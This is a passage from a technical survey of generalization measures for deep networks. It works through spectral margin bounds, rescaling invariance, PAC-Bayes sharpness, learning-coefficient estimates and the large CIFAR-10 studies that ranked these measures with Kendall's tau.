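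### How a margin bound works

The best-known bound of this kind is due to Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖R/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared lengths, and Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. R is the spectral complexity, which for ReLU networks is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction for how far each layer's weight matrix is from a reference matrix chosen in advance. Since ‖X‖ grows like √n, the main term shrinks like 1/√n if R and γ stay the same.

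Like the proof by Muta and Imaizumi, this one bounds a covering number. It replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. Each later layer multiplies the resulting error by at most its spectral norm, so a larger product of these norms requires a finer list. The margin determines how much error is acceptable, because the predicted class of an example with margin γ doesn't change if every score moves by less than γ/2. With large margins and small spectral norms, a short list is enough, so the covering number is low.

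The bound holds for all networks at once, so it applies to whichever one training produces. But it is only an upper bound, so a network with a higher R/γ does not necessarily have a larger generalization gap.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the measure on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, using CIFAR-10 images and plain SGD without regularization. They trained one copy on the true labels and another on random labels, where training cannot help predict the labels of new images. The two networks had similar raw margins, but once these were divided by R‖X‖/n, the network trained on true labels had clearly larger margins. The product of spectral norms also kept growing during training after the generalization gap had levelled off, and dividing the product by the margin removed this growth.

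Neyshabur and colleagues ran a similar test on VGG, another convolutional network, with subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. They computed four norms (a product of Frobenius norms, two versions of the path norm, and the spectral product) and divided each by the margin. All four ratios were higher with random labels than with true ones, and the difference grew with the number of examples.

These are easy tests, because a network trained on random labels must memorize every example. Jiang and colleagues warn that random labels change the dataset artificially, so a measure that succeeds on these tests may not work for networks trained normally. Bartlett and colleagues also found that normalized margins on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. This suggests caution too, because a network trained on CIFAR-100's true labels does generalize to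 some extent.

### Why the numbers are vacuous

Jiang and colleagues restate a similar bound for convolutional networks with its constants. Its main term is

84·B · Σ k_i√c_i · Π ‖W_i‖₂ · √( Σ ‖W_i − W_i⁰‖_F² / ‖W_i‖₂² ) / (γ√n)

where B is the length of the longest input, k_i the width of the filters in layer i and c_i its number of channels. Take an invented network with ten layers of 3×3 filters and 100 channels each, trained on 50,000 images. Suppose that B and every spectral norm are 1, and that each layer has moved from its initialization by a distance of 1. No margin can then exceed about 1.4, so γ = 1 is generous.

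The term is about 356. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 excludes no possible error rate and is called vacuous. This bound would fall below 1 only with more than six billion images.

The excess comes partly from the constant 84 and the width factors, which may be artefacts of the proof, and partly from using the worst case at every layer. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether an average over the data could replace the worst-case amplification. Neyshabur and colleagues note that, without further conditions on the weights, bounds of this type must grow exponentially with depth.

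*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which leading bounds increased with the size of the training set while the generalization gap shrank. Such a bound is valid at every size but predicts the wrong direction of change, which better constants would not fix. Researchers derive most norm measures by dropping the constants from a bound. The proof no longer supports the resulting measure, so only experiments can show whether it ranks networks correctly.

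### The support vector machine

Even a bound that matched the test error exactly would not show that its norm causes good generalization. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that assigns an input x to class y = 1 or y = −1 according to the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. The machine uses the shortest weight vector w that satisfies y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1 on every training example, so the closest training example lies at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary between the classes.

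When the number of examples n is much larger than the input dimension, classical theory explains the low test error from the dimension alone. But the classifier may do equally well as the dimension grows, which requires a different explanation. Suppose some vector w* satisfies y⟨w*, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every possible example (x, y). The learned vector is at most as long as w*, which gives a bound on the test error that increases with the length of w*, decreases with n and does not depend on the dimension. Since w* is unknown, a similar bound can use the length of the learned vector instead.

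That second bound is valid, but the test error does not depend on the length of w. Suppose the learned w has length 5, so the nearest example is 0.2 from the boundary. Dividing w by ten reduces its length to 0.5 and leaves every prediction unchanged. Using 0.5 in the formula would give a much lower number, but the theorem does not cover the rescaled vector, because y⟨w, x⟩ is now below 1 for some examples.

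The norm is an effect of the data and the algorithm. When examples lie close to the boundary, the problem is harder and the algorithm has to choose a longer vector. As long as the same algorithm picks the vector, its length indicates how hard the problem was and can predict the error. Changing the length afterwards breaks this connection. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that insisting on a causal measure could exclude some measures that work well over a wide range of conditions.

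Weight decay shrinks the norm and often improves test performance, but this doesn't show that the norm predicts generalization, because weight decay acts during training and changes which function the network learns. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the question of whether penalizing a quantity helps from the question of whether its value explains the differences between many trained networks. Penalizing a quantity can help even when its value doesn't explain those differences.

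### Rescaling a small network

A network with two weights shows which measures change when the function does not. Let f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x) with w₁ positive. The data follow y = relu(x) plus noise of variance 1, and the inputs satisfy E[relu(x)²] = 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the population loss is

L = 1/2 + (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2

so every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 is optimal and computes the same function. We can move along this curve from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1).

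| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared parameter norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Squared distance from an initialization at (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 90.41 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1 | 1 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Fisher-Rao norm | 4 | 4 |
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The trace of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, is the sum of the loss's curvature in all directions. On this curve it equals w₁² + w₂², the same as the squared parameter norm. The table omits the margin because this is a regression problem, but in a classifier the same rescaling would not change any scores, and therefore would not change any margins.

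The LLC follows from the volume definition. The loss is within ε of its minimum in a strip around the curve where |w₁w₂ − 1| is below √(2ε). The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 everywhere on the curve. The strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1) because the product w₁w₂ changes faster there, but this affects only the constant c in the volume formula.

Weight decay makes the parameter norm more informative. Among all pairs with w₁w₂ = 1, the penalty is lowest at (1, 1), so training with a little weight decay should end near that point instead of at (10, 0.1). The smallest squared norm for a given product is 2|w₁w₂|, which depends only on the function. This may be why Cheng and colleagues find that the parameter norm, paired with a sharpness measure, can explain the generalization gap well for networks trained by SGD with weight decay, even though rescaling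 changes the norm.

### What invariance is worth

A measure that rises from 2 to 100 while the function stays the same cannot determine the generalization gap. Measures that are invariant to rescaling avoid this problem but can still fail to predict the gap. The parameter count is invariant, but it is the same for all trained copies of an architecture, so it cannot explain differences between their gaps. The product of spectral norms is also unchanged by the rescaling above, but in the study by Jiang and colleagues it tended to be higher for networks with smaller gaps.

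A network's weights can also change in more ways than the example shows without changing its function. Suppose the network has two hidden units, each with input weight 1 and output weight 0.5, so it still computes relu(x). Multiplying the first unit's input weight by ten and dividing its output weight by ten raises the product of spectral norms from 1 to about 5. Rescaling leaves the product unchanged only when it applies one factor to a whole layer. The path norm stays at about 0.71 because it is invariant to rescaling single units.

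But the path norm rises to about 13.5 if both input weights return to 1 and the output weights become 10 and −9, even though the two units largely cancel and the function is still relu(x). The squared Fisher-Rao norm stays at 4 and the LLC at 1/2. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting the average score for each input. This measure depends only on the function, and they found it more robust than their measures based on weights.

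The LLC does not have this full invariance. For example, if the first unit has input and output weights of 1 and the second has an output weight of 0, the LLC depends on the second unit's input weight. If that weight is 1, a small change in the second unit's output weight has the same effect as a small change in the first's, so the loss still depends on only one combination of weights and λ = 1/2. If it is −1, the second unit responds to negative inputs, where the first unit outputs zero. Any nonzero output weight on the second unit then adds an error that the first unit cannot offset, so λ = 1.

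Both versions compute relu(x), so they have the same test loss and the same gap. Every norm defined above is equal for them except the distance from initialization, but the LLC differs. By the standard used against the parameter norm, this difference is a defect in a predictor for a single trained network. The difference makes more sense in Watanabe's theory, which averages over the weights near a solution. Near the second version, the network has an additional way to fit noise, and a posterior average would include some of those fits.

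This example also shows that the LLC depends on the data distribution, through the population loss. If negative inputs never occur, the second unit's output weight has no effect on the loss, and λ falls from 1 to 1/2 although no weight has changed. The LLC estimate likewise depends on the training set through the training loss. The margin and the Fisher-Rao norm depend on the data through the network's outputs. The parameter, spectral and path norms use only the weights, so a change in the data affects them only if retraining changes the weights.

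## Sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures

Sharpness is the amount by which the training loss rises when the weights move away from the trained solution. Keskar and colleagues proposed it as a predictor of generalization in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), after observing that networks trained with large batches did worse on new data than networks trained with small ones. PAC-Bayes bounds give a mathematical reason to expect sharpness and generalization to be related. The learning coefficient λ also appears in the lowest value that one form of the bound can take.

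### The bound

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns networks with random weights. Before seeing the data, we fix a prior P, a probability distribution over weight settings. After training we choose another distribution Q, which may depend on the data in any way. Researchers usually call Q the posterior, although it need not be the Bayesian one. In the version that Jiang and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every Q satisfies

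E_Q[test error] ≤ E_Q[training error] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

E_Q is the average over networks drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the same networks, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights improbable under P. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.012 for a divergence of zero and 0.22 for a divergence of 5,000. For divergences above about 100,000, the square root exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous.

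The proof is short. For a network chosen in advance, let Δ be the amount by which its test error exceeds its training error, or zero if it doesn't. By Hoeffding's inequality, Δ exceeds x with probability at most exp(−2nx²), so the average of exp(2(n − 1)Δ²) over training sets is at most n. Because P does not depend on the data, the same limit holds when we also average over networks drawn from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over P for the actual training set is then at most n/δ. A change-of-measure inequality transfers this result from P to Q. For any quantity X,

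E_Q[X] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(X)]

Setting X = 2(n − 1)Δ² gives the bound.

The guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn from Q, but in practice people use the trained network. They therefore usually centre Q on the trained weights w and keep the noise small enough that most networks drawn from Q behave like the trained one.

### Gaussian noise

Neyshabur and colleagues make both distributions Gaussian, with the same variance σ² for every weight. P has its centre at zero and Q at w. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². With u for the noise, a slightly looser version of the bound becomes

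E[test error at w + u] ≤ training error at w + expected sharpness + 4√( (‖w‖²/(2σ²) + log(2n/δ)) / n )

The expected sharpness is the average training error at w + u minus the training error at w. Raising σ lowers the norm term and usually raises the expected sharpness, so the bound is low only if both are small at the same σ.

This requirement is very hard for large networks to meet. With ω weights, the noise vector has a length of about σ√ω, so the divergence equals ω/2 times the squared ratio of the weight vector's length to the noise vector's. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, the divergence stays below 100,000 only if the noise vector is at least 2.2 times as long as the weight vector w. Few trained networks would still classify well with that much noise added to their weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*, obtained bounds below 1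 by numerically optimizing Q over a large family of Gaussians. Such an optimization required too much computation for Jiang and colleagues to run it on thousands of networks.

The formula also shows why sharpness alone cannot guarantee generalization. Rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing the function, and only the norm term compensates. In experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues, worst-case sharpness was sometimes lower for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true labels. When they compared networks at the same expected sharpness, such as 0.05, the ones trained on random labels had larger norms.

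They also trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but their test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone again predicted test error poorly, and combining it with the norm worked better. In another experiment, on two-layer networks of increasing width, the combined measure failed because it did not keep falling beyond 128 hidden units, although generalization continued to improve.

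### The versions in the large studies

Using the bound as a complexity measure requires choosing σ. For each network, Jiang and colleagues choose the largest σ that keeps the perturbed network's training error at or below 0.1, because a fixed σ would barely affect the error of some networks and greatly raise that of others. The perturbed networks then all have about the same training error, so their bounds differ only in the complexity term.

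| Measure | Noise | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| pacbayes-orig | Gaussian, standard deviation σ | ‖w‖²/(4σ²) + log(n/δ) + 10 |
| sharpness-orig | Worst case, each weight moves by at most α | ‖w‖² log(2ω)/(4α²) + log(n/δ) + 10 |
| 1/σ′ (pacbayes-mag) | Gaussian, variance σ′²w_i² + 0.001² for weight i | 1/σ′² |
| 1/α′ (sharpness-mag) | Worst case, weight i moves by at most α′\|w_i\| + 0.001 | 1/α′² |

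The suffix "orig" means that the norm is the distance from the origin, and "init" means that it is the distance from the initial weights. The constant 10 accounts for choosing σ after training. P depends on σ but must be independent of the data, so the bound must hold for every candidate value of σ at once. There are fewer than 20,000 candidates, which adds log 20,000 ≈ 9.9.

In the worst-case version, the perturbed training error is the highest error that any change within the limit α can produce. Its derivation starts from the same Gaussian noise. With a million weights and δ = 0.05, all the noise values stay within about six standard deviations with high probability, so the worst error within that range is an upper limit on the error of nearly every draw. Replacing the average with a maximum makes the bound looser, but the resulting measure ranked networks better than the average version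 did.

The magnitude-aware versions perturb each weight in proportion to its size. Equal noise on every weight flips the signs of many small weights, which limits how much noise the network can tolerate. Proportional noise also makes the measures less sensitive to rescaling. In the network w₂·relu(w₁x) from the previous section, proportional noise changes the product w₁w₂ to w₁w₂(1 + a)(1 + b), where a and b are the relative changes. The effect depends only on the product, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) tolerate the same relative noise, apart from the effect of the small constant 0.001.

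Inserting proportional noise into the full PAC-Bayes bound gives a complexity term that sums a separate logarithm for each weight. The term therefore depends on the number of weights as well as on how much noise they tolerate. Jiang and colleagues tested both this term and the simpler 1/α′², and found that 1/α′² predicted generalization better.

They find σ by binary search, assuming that the error rises steadily with the noise. To find α, they must also search for the most damaging direction. They do this by gradient ascent on the cross-entropy, because the error rate has no useful gradient. They start from a slightly perturbed point because the gradient at a converged solution is weak. Gradient ascent can miss the worst direction, which makes the measured α too large. Before measuring, they merge each batch-normalization layer, which rescales the values inside the network, into the preceding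 convolution. Otherwise, rescaling the weights could change the sharpness without changing the function the network computes.

### From the bound to the free energy

The choice of a Gaussian Q is a convenience, and a different Q might give a lower bound. The best one is easy to find if the bound is linear in the KL divergence. Let L be the population loss and L_n the training loss, both logarithmic, and suppose the loss on every example lies between 0 and B. Applying the change-of-measure inequality to X = nβ(L − L_n), with β fixed in advance, gives

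E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L_n] + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/(nβ) + βB²/8

Only nβ·E_Q[L_n] + KL(Q‖P) depends on Q. Let Z be the average of exp(−nβL_n(w)) over the prior, and let Q* be the distribution with density P(w)·exp(−nβL_n(w))/Z, which statisticians call the Gibbs posterior. Then, by rearranging the definitions,

nβ·E_Q[L_n] + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) − log Z

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the minimum is −log Z, reached at Q = Q*. At β = 1, Q* is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, Z is the marginal likelihood and −log Z is the free energy.

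Singular learning theory describes how the free energy grows with n. For a neighbourhood of a local minimum w*, Lau and colleagues give it as

F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n + smaller terms

where λ is the LLC at w*. Dividing by n turns the lowest value of the bound into L_n(w*) + (λ log n)/n, plus log(1/δ)/n, B²/8 and the smaller terms. The learning coefficient takes the place that ‖w‖²/(2σ²) had in the Gaussian bound.

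Watanabe's law for Bayesian prediction gives an excess test loss of λ/n, without the bound's log n factor. At n = 50,000, log n is 10.8, so λ = 500 gives an excess of 0.01 under the law and a complexity term of 0.108 in the bound. Dividing the marginal likelihood of n + 1 examples by that of n examples gives the Bayesian predictive probability of the additional example, so each new example raises the expected free energy by the current Bayesian test loss, about L₀ + λ/n. Summing λ/k over training sizes k from 1 to n gives about λ log n. The bound's term, (λ log n)/n, is therefore the excess loss averaged over all training sizes up to n, while λ/n is the excess at size n.

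The bound is a weak guarantee because the term B²/8 does not shrink as n grows, and it is already 0.125 for B = 1. A lower β reduces this term but increases the complexity term.

Another problem with the local version is that P has to be fixed before training, whereas the neighbourhood of w* is known only afterwards. With a fixed prior, the free energy of a neighbourhood also contains a constant that depends on the neighbourhood's prior probability. Suppose a network has a million weights, and its loss is quadratic in 1,000 directions around w* and flat in the other 999,000. Then λ = 500, and with n = 50,000 examples, λ log n is about 5,400. Halving the radius of the neighbourhood halves the integral in each flat direction, which adds about 692,000 to the free energy. This amount doesn't grow with n, so the asymptotic formula can omit it, but here it is more than a hundred times larger than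 λ log n.

### Two averages of the rise in loss

Expected sharpness and the LLC estimate are both based on the average rise in training loss when the weights are perturbed from a trained solution. Lau and colleagues note this similarity. Apart from the factor nβ*, where β* = 1/log n, their estimate is a PAC-Bayes sharpness measure with a particular choice of Q, the distribution over weights.

| | Expected sharpness | LLC estimate |
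|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the weights | Gaussian around w*, equal variance in all directions | Local posterior at β*, with more probability where the loss is low |
| What determines the size of the noise | σ, chosen by the researcher or by the rule of 10% error | The loss surface, n and γ |
| Reported number | Average rise in loss, or the tolerated noise | Average rise in loss times nβ* |
| Sampling | Independent draws | A chain of SGLD steps |

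In PAC-Bayes terms, the LLC sampler draws from the Gibbs posterior at β*, with a Gaussian prior centred at w* with variance 1/γ. This prior depends on the training data, so the estimate does not give a valid bound.

The LLC estimate has no norm term. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that sharpness needs one, but they considered noise whose size is chosen independently of the weights. If a rescaling multiplies the curvature of the loss in some direction by a hundred, Gaussian noise of fixed size in that direction raises the loss a hundred times as much. The local posterior becomes about ten times narrower in that direction, so the average rise in loss under it stays about the same, and would stay exactly the same without the term in γ.

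Lau and colleagues argue that a Gaussian is a questionable choice for neural networks because the posterior around a singular solution is not Gaussian. It may follow a curved valley or several valleys that cross, and adding equal noise in all directions mostly moves the weights out of such a region.

### A quadratic loss

A quadratic loss shows the difference between the two averages exactly. Suppose that moving by a distance u_i along direction i raises the training loss by h_i u_i²/2, where h_i is the curvature. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian H. Under Gaussian noise, u_i² averages σ² in every direction, so

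expected sharpness = σ² Σ h_i / 2 = σ² tr(H)/2

The density of the local posterior along direction i is proportional to exp(−(nβ*h_i + γ)u_i²/2). This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβ*h_i + γ), so steep directions get less noise than flat ones. Multiplying the average rise by nβ* gives the direction's contribution to the LLC estimate:

nβ*h_i / (2(nβ*h_i + γ))

As n grows, this tends to 1/2 for any positive curvature. With 50,000 examples, nβ* is about 4,620, and the contributions are as follows.

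| Curvature h | Expected sharpness at σ = 0.1 | LLC estimate, γ = 1 | LLC estimate, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.4999 | 0.489 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.489 | 0.158 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 0.158 | 0.0023 |

The expected sharpness falls by a factor of 10,000 from the top row to the bottom, while the exact LLC is 1/2 in all three rows.

Suppose two regular minima each have d parameters, but one has 100 times the curvature of the other in every direction. Their expected sharpness differs by a factor of 100, but both have an LLC of d/2, so the exact LLC ranks them equally. Watanabe's law supports the LLC here, because if the model is regular and contains the true distribution, the excess test loss at large n is d/(2n), whatever the curvature.

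The free energy does depend on the curvature, but only through a term that stays constant as n grows. Lau and colleagues quote the classical approximation, nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n + (1/2) log det H, where the last term contains the curvature. With 1,000 parameters, raising every curvature from 0.01 to 1 increases this term by about 2,300, which is still considerable compared with the 5,400 from (d/2) log n at 50,000 examples. But det H is zero if any direction has no curvature, which is normal in neural networks, and its logarithm is then undefined.

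The practical LLC estimate combines properties of sharpness and the exact LLC. A direction contributes almost 1/2 if its curvature is far above γ/(nβ*). If its curvature is far below this threshold, its contribution is proportional to the curvature, as in expected sharpness. In effect, the estimate is half a soft count of the directions above the threshold. Bayesian statisticians have long used the same sum, without the factor of one half, as the effective number of parameters.

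At 50,000 examples the threshold is about 0.0002 for γ = 1 and 0.02 for γ = 100. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and γ = 100 for a small language model and a ReLU network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The estimates for the MNIST network, which has about 1.9 million weights, are around 1,000. Lau and colleagues take such low values as a sign of how degenerate the solutions are, but at γ = 100 a direction with a curvature of 0.001 adds only about 0.03 to the estimate instead of 1/2. Estimates with different values of γ are therefore not comparable.

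The localizing term also affects directions that are flatter than quadratic. For a loss that rises as u⁴, the Hessian is zero at the minimum, so a sharpness measure that uses the trace of the Hessian misses this direction. Gaussian noise still raises the loss, by 3σ⁴ on average. The exact LLC is 1/4. With 50,000 examples, the formula for the estimate gives about 0.249 for γ = 1 but only 0.16 for γ = 100, because at γ = 100 the localizing term confines the sampler about as strongly as the loss does.

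### What a short chain measures

These formulas assume that the sampler has run long enough to reach its final distribution. The chain starts at w* and spreads outward, fastest relative to its final width in steep directions. If each step adds noise with variance s, then after T steps the variance along a quadratic direction is

(1 − exp(−s(nβ*h + γ)T)) / (nβ*h + γ)

In the learning-rate experiments on ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used s = 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and chains of 3,000 steps, and kept the last 10% of each chain. By then, the variance in a direction with curvature 1 would have reached 93% of its final value, and the direction would contribute 0.46 to the estimate. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the variance would have reached less than 3% of its final value, so the direction would contribute 0.013 instead of 0.489.

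In the flatter direction, the chain is still close to a free random walk with a standard deviation of 0.024. That direction's contribution to the LLC estimate is almost exactly nβ* times the expected sharpness for Gaussian noise of that size. For much of a ResNet's loss surface, an LLC estimate with these settings may therefore amount to a rescaled sharpness measure. The calculation ignores minibatch noise, and the share of the estimate that comes from flat directions depends on the network's actual curvatures. Lau and colleagues advise lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. But drift from many nearly flat directions would be hard to see if a few steep directions dominate the loss.

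### Rescaling and the localizing term

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network without changing its function leaves the exact LLC unchanged, but it can change an estimate made with a fixed γ, because the localizing term penalizes the ordinary distance from w*, which depends on the scale of the weights. For example, multiplying a layer's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten divides the curvature in the incoming weights by 100. With γ = 100, a direction in those weights that contributed 0.489 to the estimate then contributes 0.158. The curvature in the outgoing weights is multiplied by 100, but a contribution of 0.489 can rise only to 0.5, so the estimate usually falls.

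The estimate nevertheless stayed constant in the test that rescaled small ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude. Lau and colleagues, who report the test in an appendix, computed the loss on all the data instead of small batches and tested only this one symmetry. They also scaled the sampler's steps by hand to match the rescaling. In practice nobody knows the right scaling factors, so the sampler would have to estimate them.

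Correctly adjusted steps let the sampler reach its target distribution faster, but γ remains part of that distribution. The appendix does not give the value of γ. At the extremes of such a range, a fixed γ of 1 would almost eliminate the contribution of one of the two layers. Since the estimate did not change, γ was probably negligible in this test or changed along with the weights. Exact invariance requires γ to change with the weights, so that the localizing term measures each weight's movement relative to its rescaled size, much as the magnitude-aware sharpness measures do.

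### The marginal-likelihood bound

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses a different PAC-Bayes bound, which needs no noise around a particular solution. Its prior P is the distribution of functions that a network computes when its weights are random, as at initialization. P(S) is the probability that such a network classifies every example in the training set S correctly. This is a marginal likelihood, with a likelihood of 1 for networks that fit all the labels and 0 for the rest.

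Q is the prior restricted to the networks that fit. Its density is P's density divided by P(S), so KL(Q‖P) = log(1/P(S)). With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, a network drawn from Q satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η,

−log(1 − test error) ≤ ( log(1/P(S)) + log n + log(1/δ) + log(1/η) ) / (n − 1)

The marginal-likelihood bound holds because a network with test error e fits n random examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Networks with high test error therefore rarely fit, and if P(S) is much larger than (1 − e)ⁿ, most of the networks that do fit must have a test error below e. For example, if P(S) is e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ and n = 50,000, with δ = η = 0.05, the bound on the test error is about 9.5%. A bound from Gaussian noise with a KL divergence of 5,000 would add 22 percentage points to the training error. The marginal-likelihood bound is tighter because it uses the fact that the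 training error is exactly zero.

Since log(1/P(S)) is a free energy for the whole parameter space, it corresponds to Watanabe's global learning coefficient, not to the LLC of a particular solution. P(S) depends on the architecture, the distribution of the initial weights and the training data, but not on the trained weights. If we train the same architecture twice on the same images, with different learning rates or batch sizes, the bound is the same for both networks, even if their test errors differ.

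A probability like e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ is too small to estimate by drawing random networks until one fits the training data. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead replace the random network with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that very wide random networks approach, and approximate the marginal likelihood under that process. Their bound can therefore compare architectures and datasets without any training, but unlike sharpness measures and LLC estimates, it can't distinguish between two copies of a network trained on the same data.

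## How large studies scored the measures and what they found

Researchers tested whether norm, margin and sharpness measures correctly rank real networks by generalization by training thousands of networks and comparing the rankings. Jiang and colleagues in 2019 and Dziugaite and colleagues in 2020 established this approach, using small convolutional networks on two image datasets. Their results are now dated, but later studies still use their measures and methods.

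### A grid of 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues asked which measures track the generalization gap when the training settings (hyperparameters) change. They chose seven settings and gave each three values.

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers |
| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels |
| Batch size | 32, 64 or 128 |
| Dropout (share of units switched off at random during training) | 0, 0.25 or 0.5 |
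| Optimizer | SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp |
| Learning rate | Three per optimizer, such as 0.1, 0.032 and 0.01 for SGD |
| Weight decay | Three per optimizer, such as 0, 0.0001 and 0.0005 for SGD |

All the combinations give 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, each trained on CIFAR-10. Repeating the experiment five times and also running it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

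Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training set reached 0.01. If every network had trained for the same number of steps, those that trained faster would have fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap. They left out data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, for a similar reason. Networks trained with augmentation generalize better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01, so a measure could score well just by reflecting which networks had used it.

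Fewer than 5% of the networks missed the threshold, and the analysis excludes them. Nearly all the others classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, so ranking them by the gap between training and test error is almost the same as ranking them by test error.

### Kendall's τ and a measure that depends only on depth

Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of networks counts as correct if the one with the higher complexity measure also has the larger gap. Then

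τ = (share of correct pairs) − (share of incorrect pairs)

so a measure with a score of τ orders a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly. The 2,187 networks form about 2.4 million pairs.

A measure can reach a high τ by tracking a single hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues describe a hypothetical measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and randomly among networks of equal depth. In their experiments, deeper networks nearly always had the smaller generalization gap when the other settings were equal. The measure would reach τ = 0.362, although it contains no information about the weights or the data. Two thirds of all pairs differ in depth, so to reach that τ it would have to order about 77% of those pairs correctly.

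They therefore introduced the granulated coefficient, Ψ. To score a measure on depth, they sort the networks into 729 groups of three that differ only in depth, compute τ within each group and average the results. This average is ψ for depth. They do the same for the other hyperparameters, and Ψ is the mean of the seven values:

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇)/7

The depth-only measure scores very well on depth, but its expected score on each of the other six hyperparameters is zero, so its Ψ cannot be much above 1/7, or 0.14. Jiang and colleagues report 0.11.

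### The scores

For comparison, they also scored a "noisy oracle", which ranks the networks by their true generalization gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or two percentage points.

| Measure | Ψ | Overall τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.434 | −0.537 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.341 | −0.263 |
| Parameter count | −0.154 | −0.175 |
| Parameter norm | 0.052 | 0.073 |
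| Inverse margin | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.373 |
| pacbayes-orig | 0.360 | 0.293 |
| sharpness-orig | 0.398 | 0.400 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness (1/α′) | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| Noisy oracle (0.02) | 0.487 | 0.714 |

Chance differences between training runs barely affect these numbers; the standard deviation of Ψ over the five repetitions was about 0.005 for most measures. However, the appendix is not fully consistent with the main results. It lists a Ψ of 0.280 for the path norm and −0.121 for the inverse margin, so even the direction of the margin's relationship with the gap is unclear.

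The path norm shows why Ψ is useful. Its overall τ of 0.373 is barely higher than the depth-only measure's 0.362, but its Ψ is almost three times as high because it also predicts generalization to some extent when hyperparameters other than depth vary.

Magnitude-aware sharpness has a higher Ψ than the noisy oracle but a much lower τ. Networks that differ in one setting often have similar generalization gaps, so an error of two percentage points can easily reverse their order. The gaps of two networks picked at random usually differ by more, so the same error reverses their order less often. A Ψ above the oracle's therefore doesn't mean that sharpness predicts the gap to within two percentage points.

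The scores for the separate hyperparameters vary widely.

| Hyperparameter varied | Spectral bound | Path norm | Magnitude-aware sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.262 | 0.252 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | −0.762 | 0.270 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | −0.665 | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| Depth | −0.908 | 0.934 | 0.824 |
| Optimizer | −0.131 | 0.153 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | −0.073 | 0.338 | 0.741 |
| Width | −0.240 | 0.178 | 0.269 |

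Magnitude-aware sharpness is the most consistent of the three measures. Leaving depth out of the average lowers the path norm's score from 0.311 to about 0.21, but lowers the sharpness score only from 0.516 to 0.46.

The spectral bound tends to rank networks in the wrong direction for every hyperparameter. Its strong negative scores still mean that it is related to the gap, and reversing its ranking would give a Ψ of 0.434, better than sharpness-orig. The strongest relationship in the study was also negative, with a Ψ of −0.541 for the full magnitude-aware sharpness bound measured from the initial weights. A bound with a negative score doesn't explain generalization, because its proof gives no reason why a higher value should go with better generalization.

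Norms that multiply over layers score poorly largely because of depth. The product of spectral norms has a ψ of −0.909 for depth, and taking the d-th root changes this to +0.909. Both versions rank networks of equal depth identically, so the other ψ values stay the same, but the overall τ rises from −0.559 to 0.102. The scores for depth therefore depend heavily on how a formula treats the number of layers, which is partly a matter of choice.

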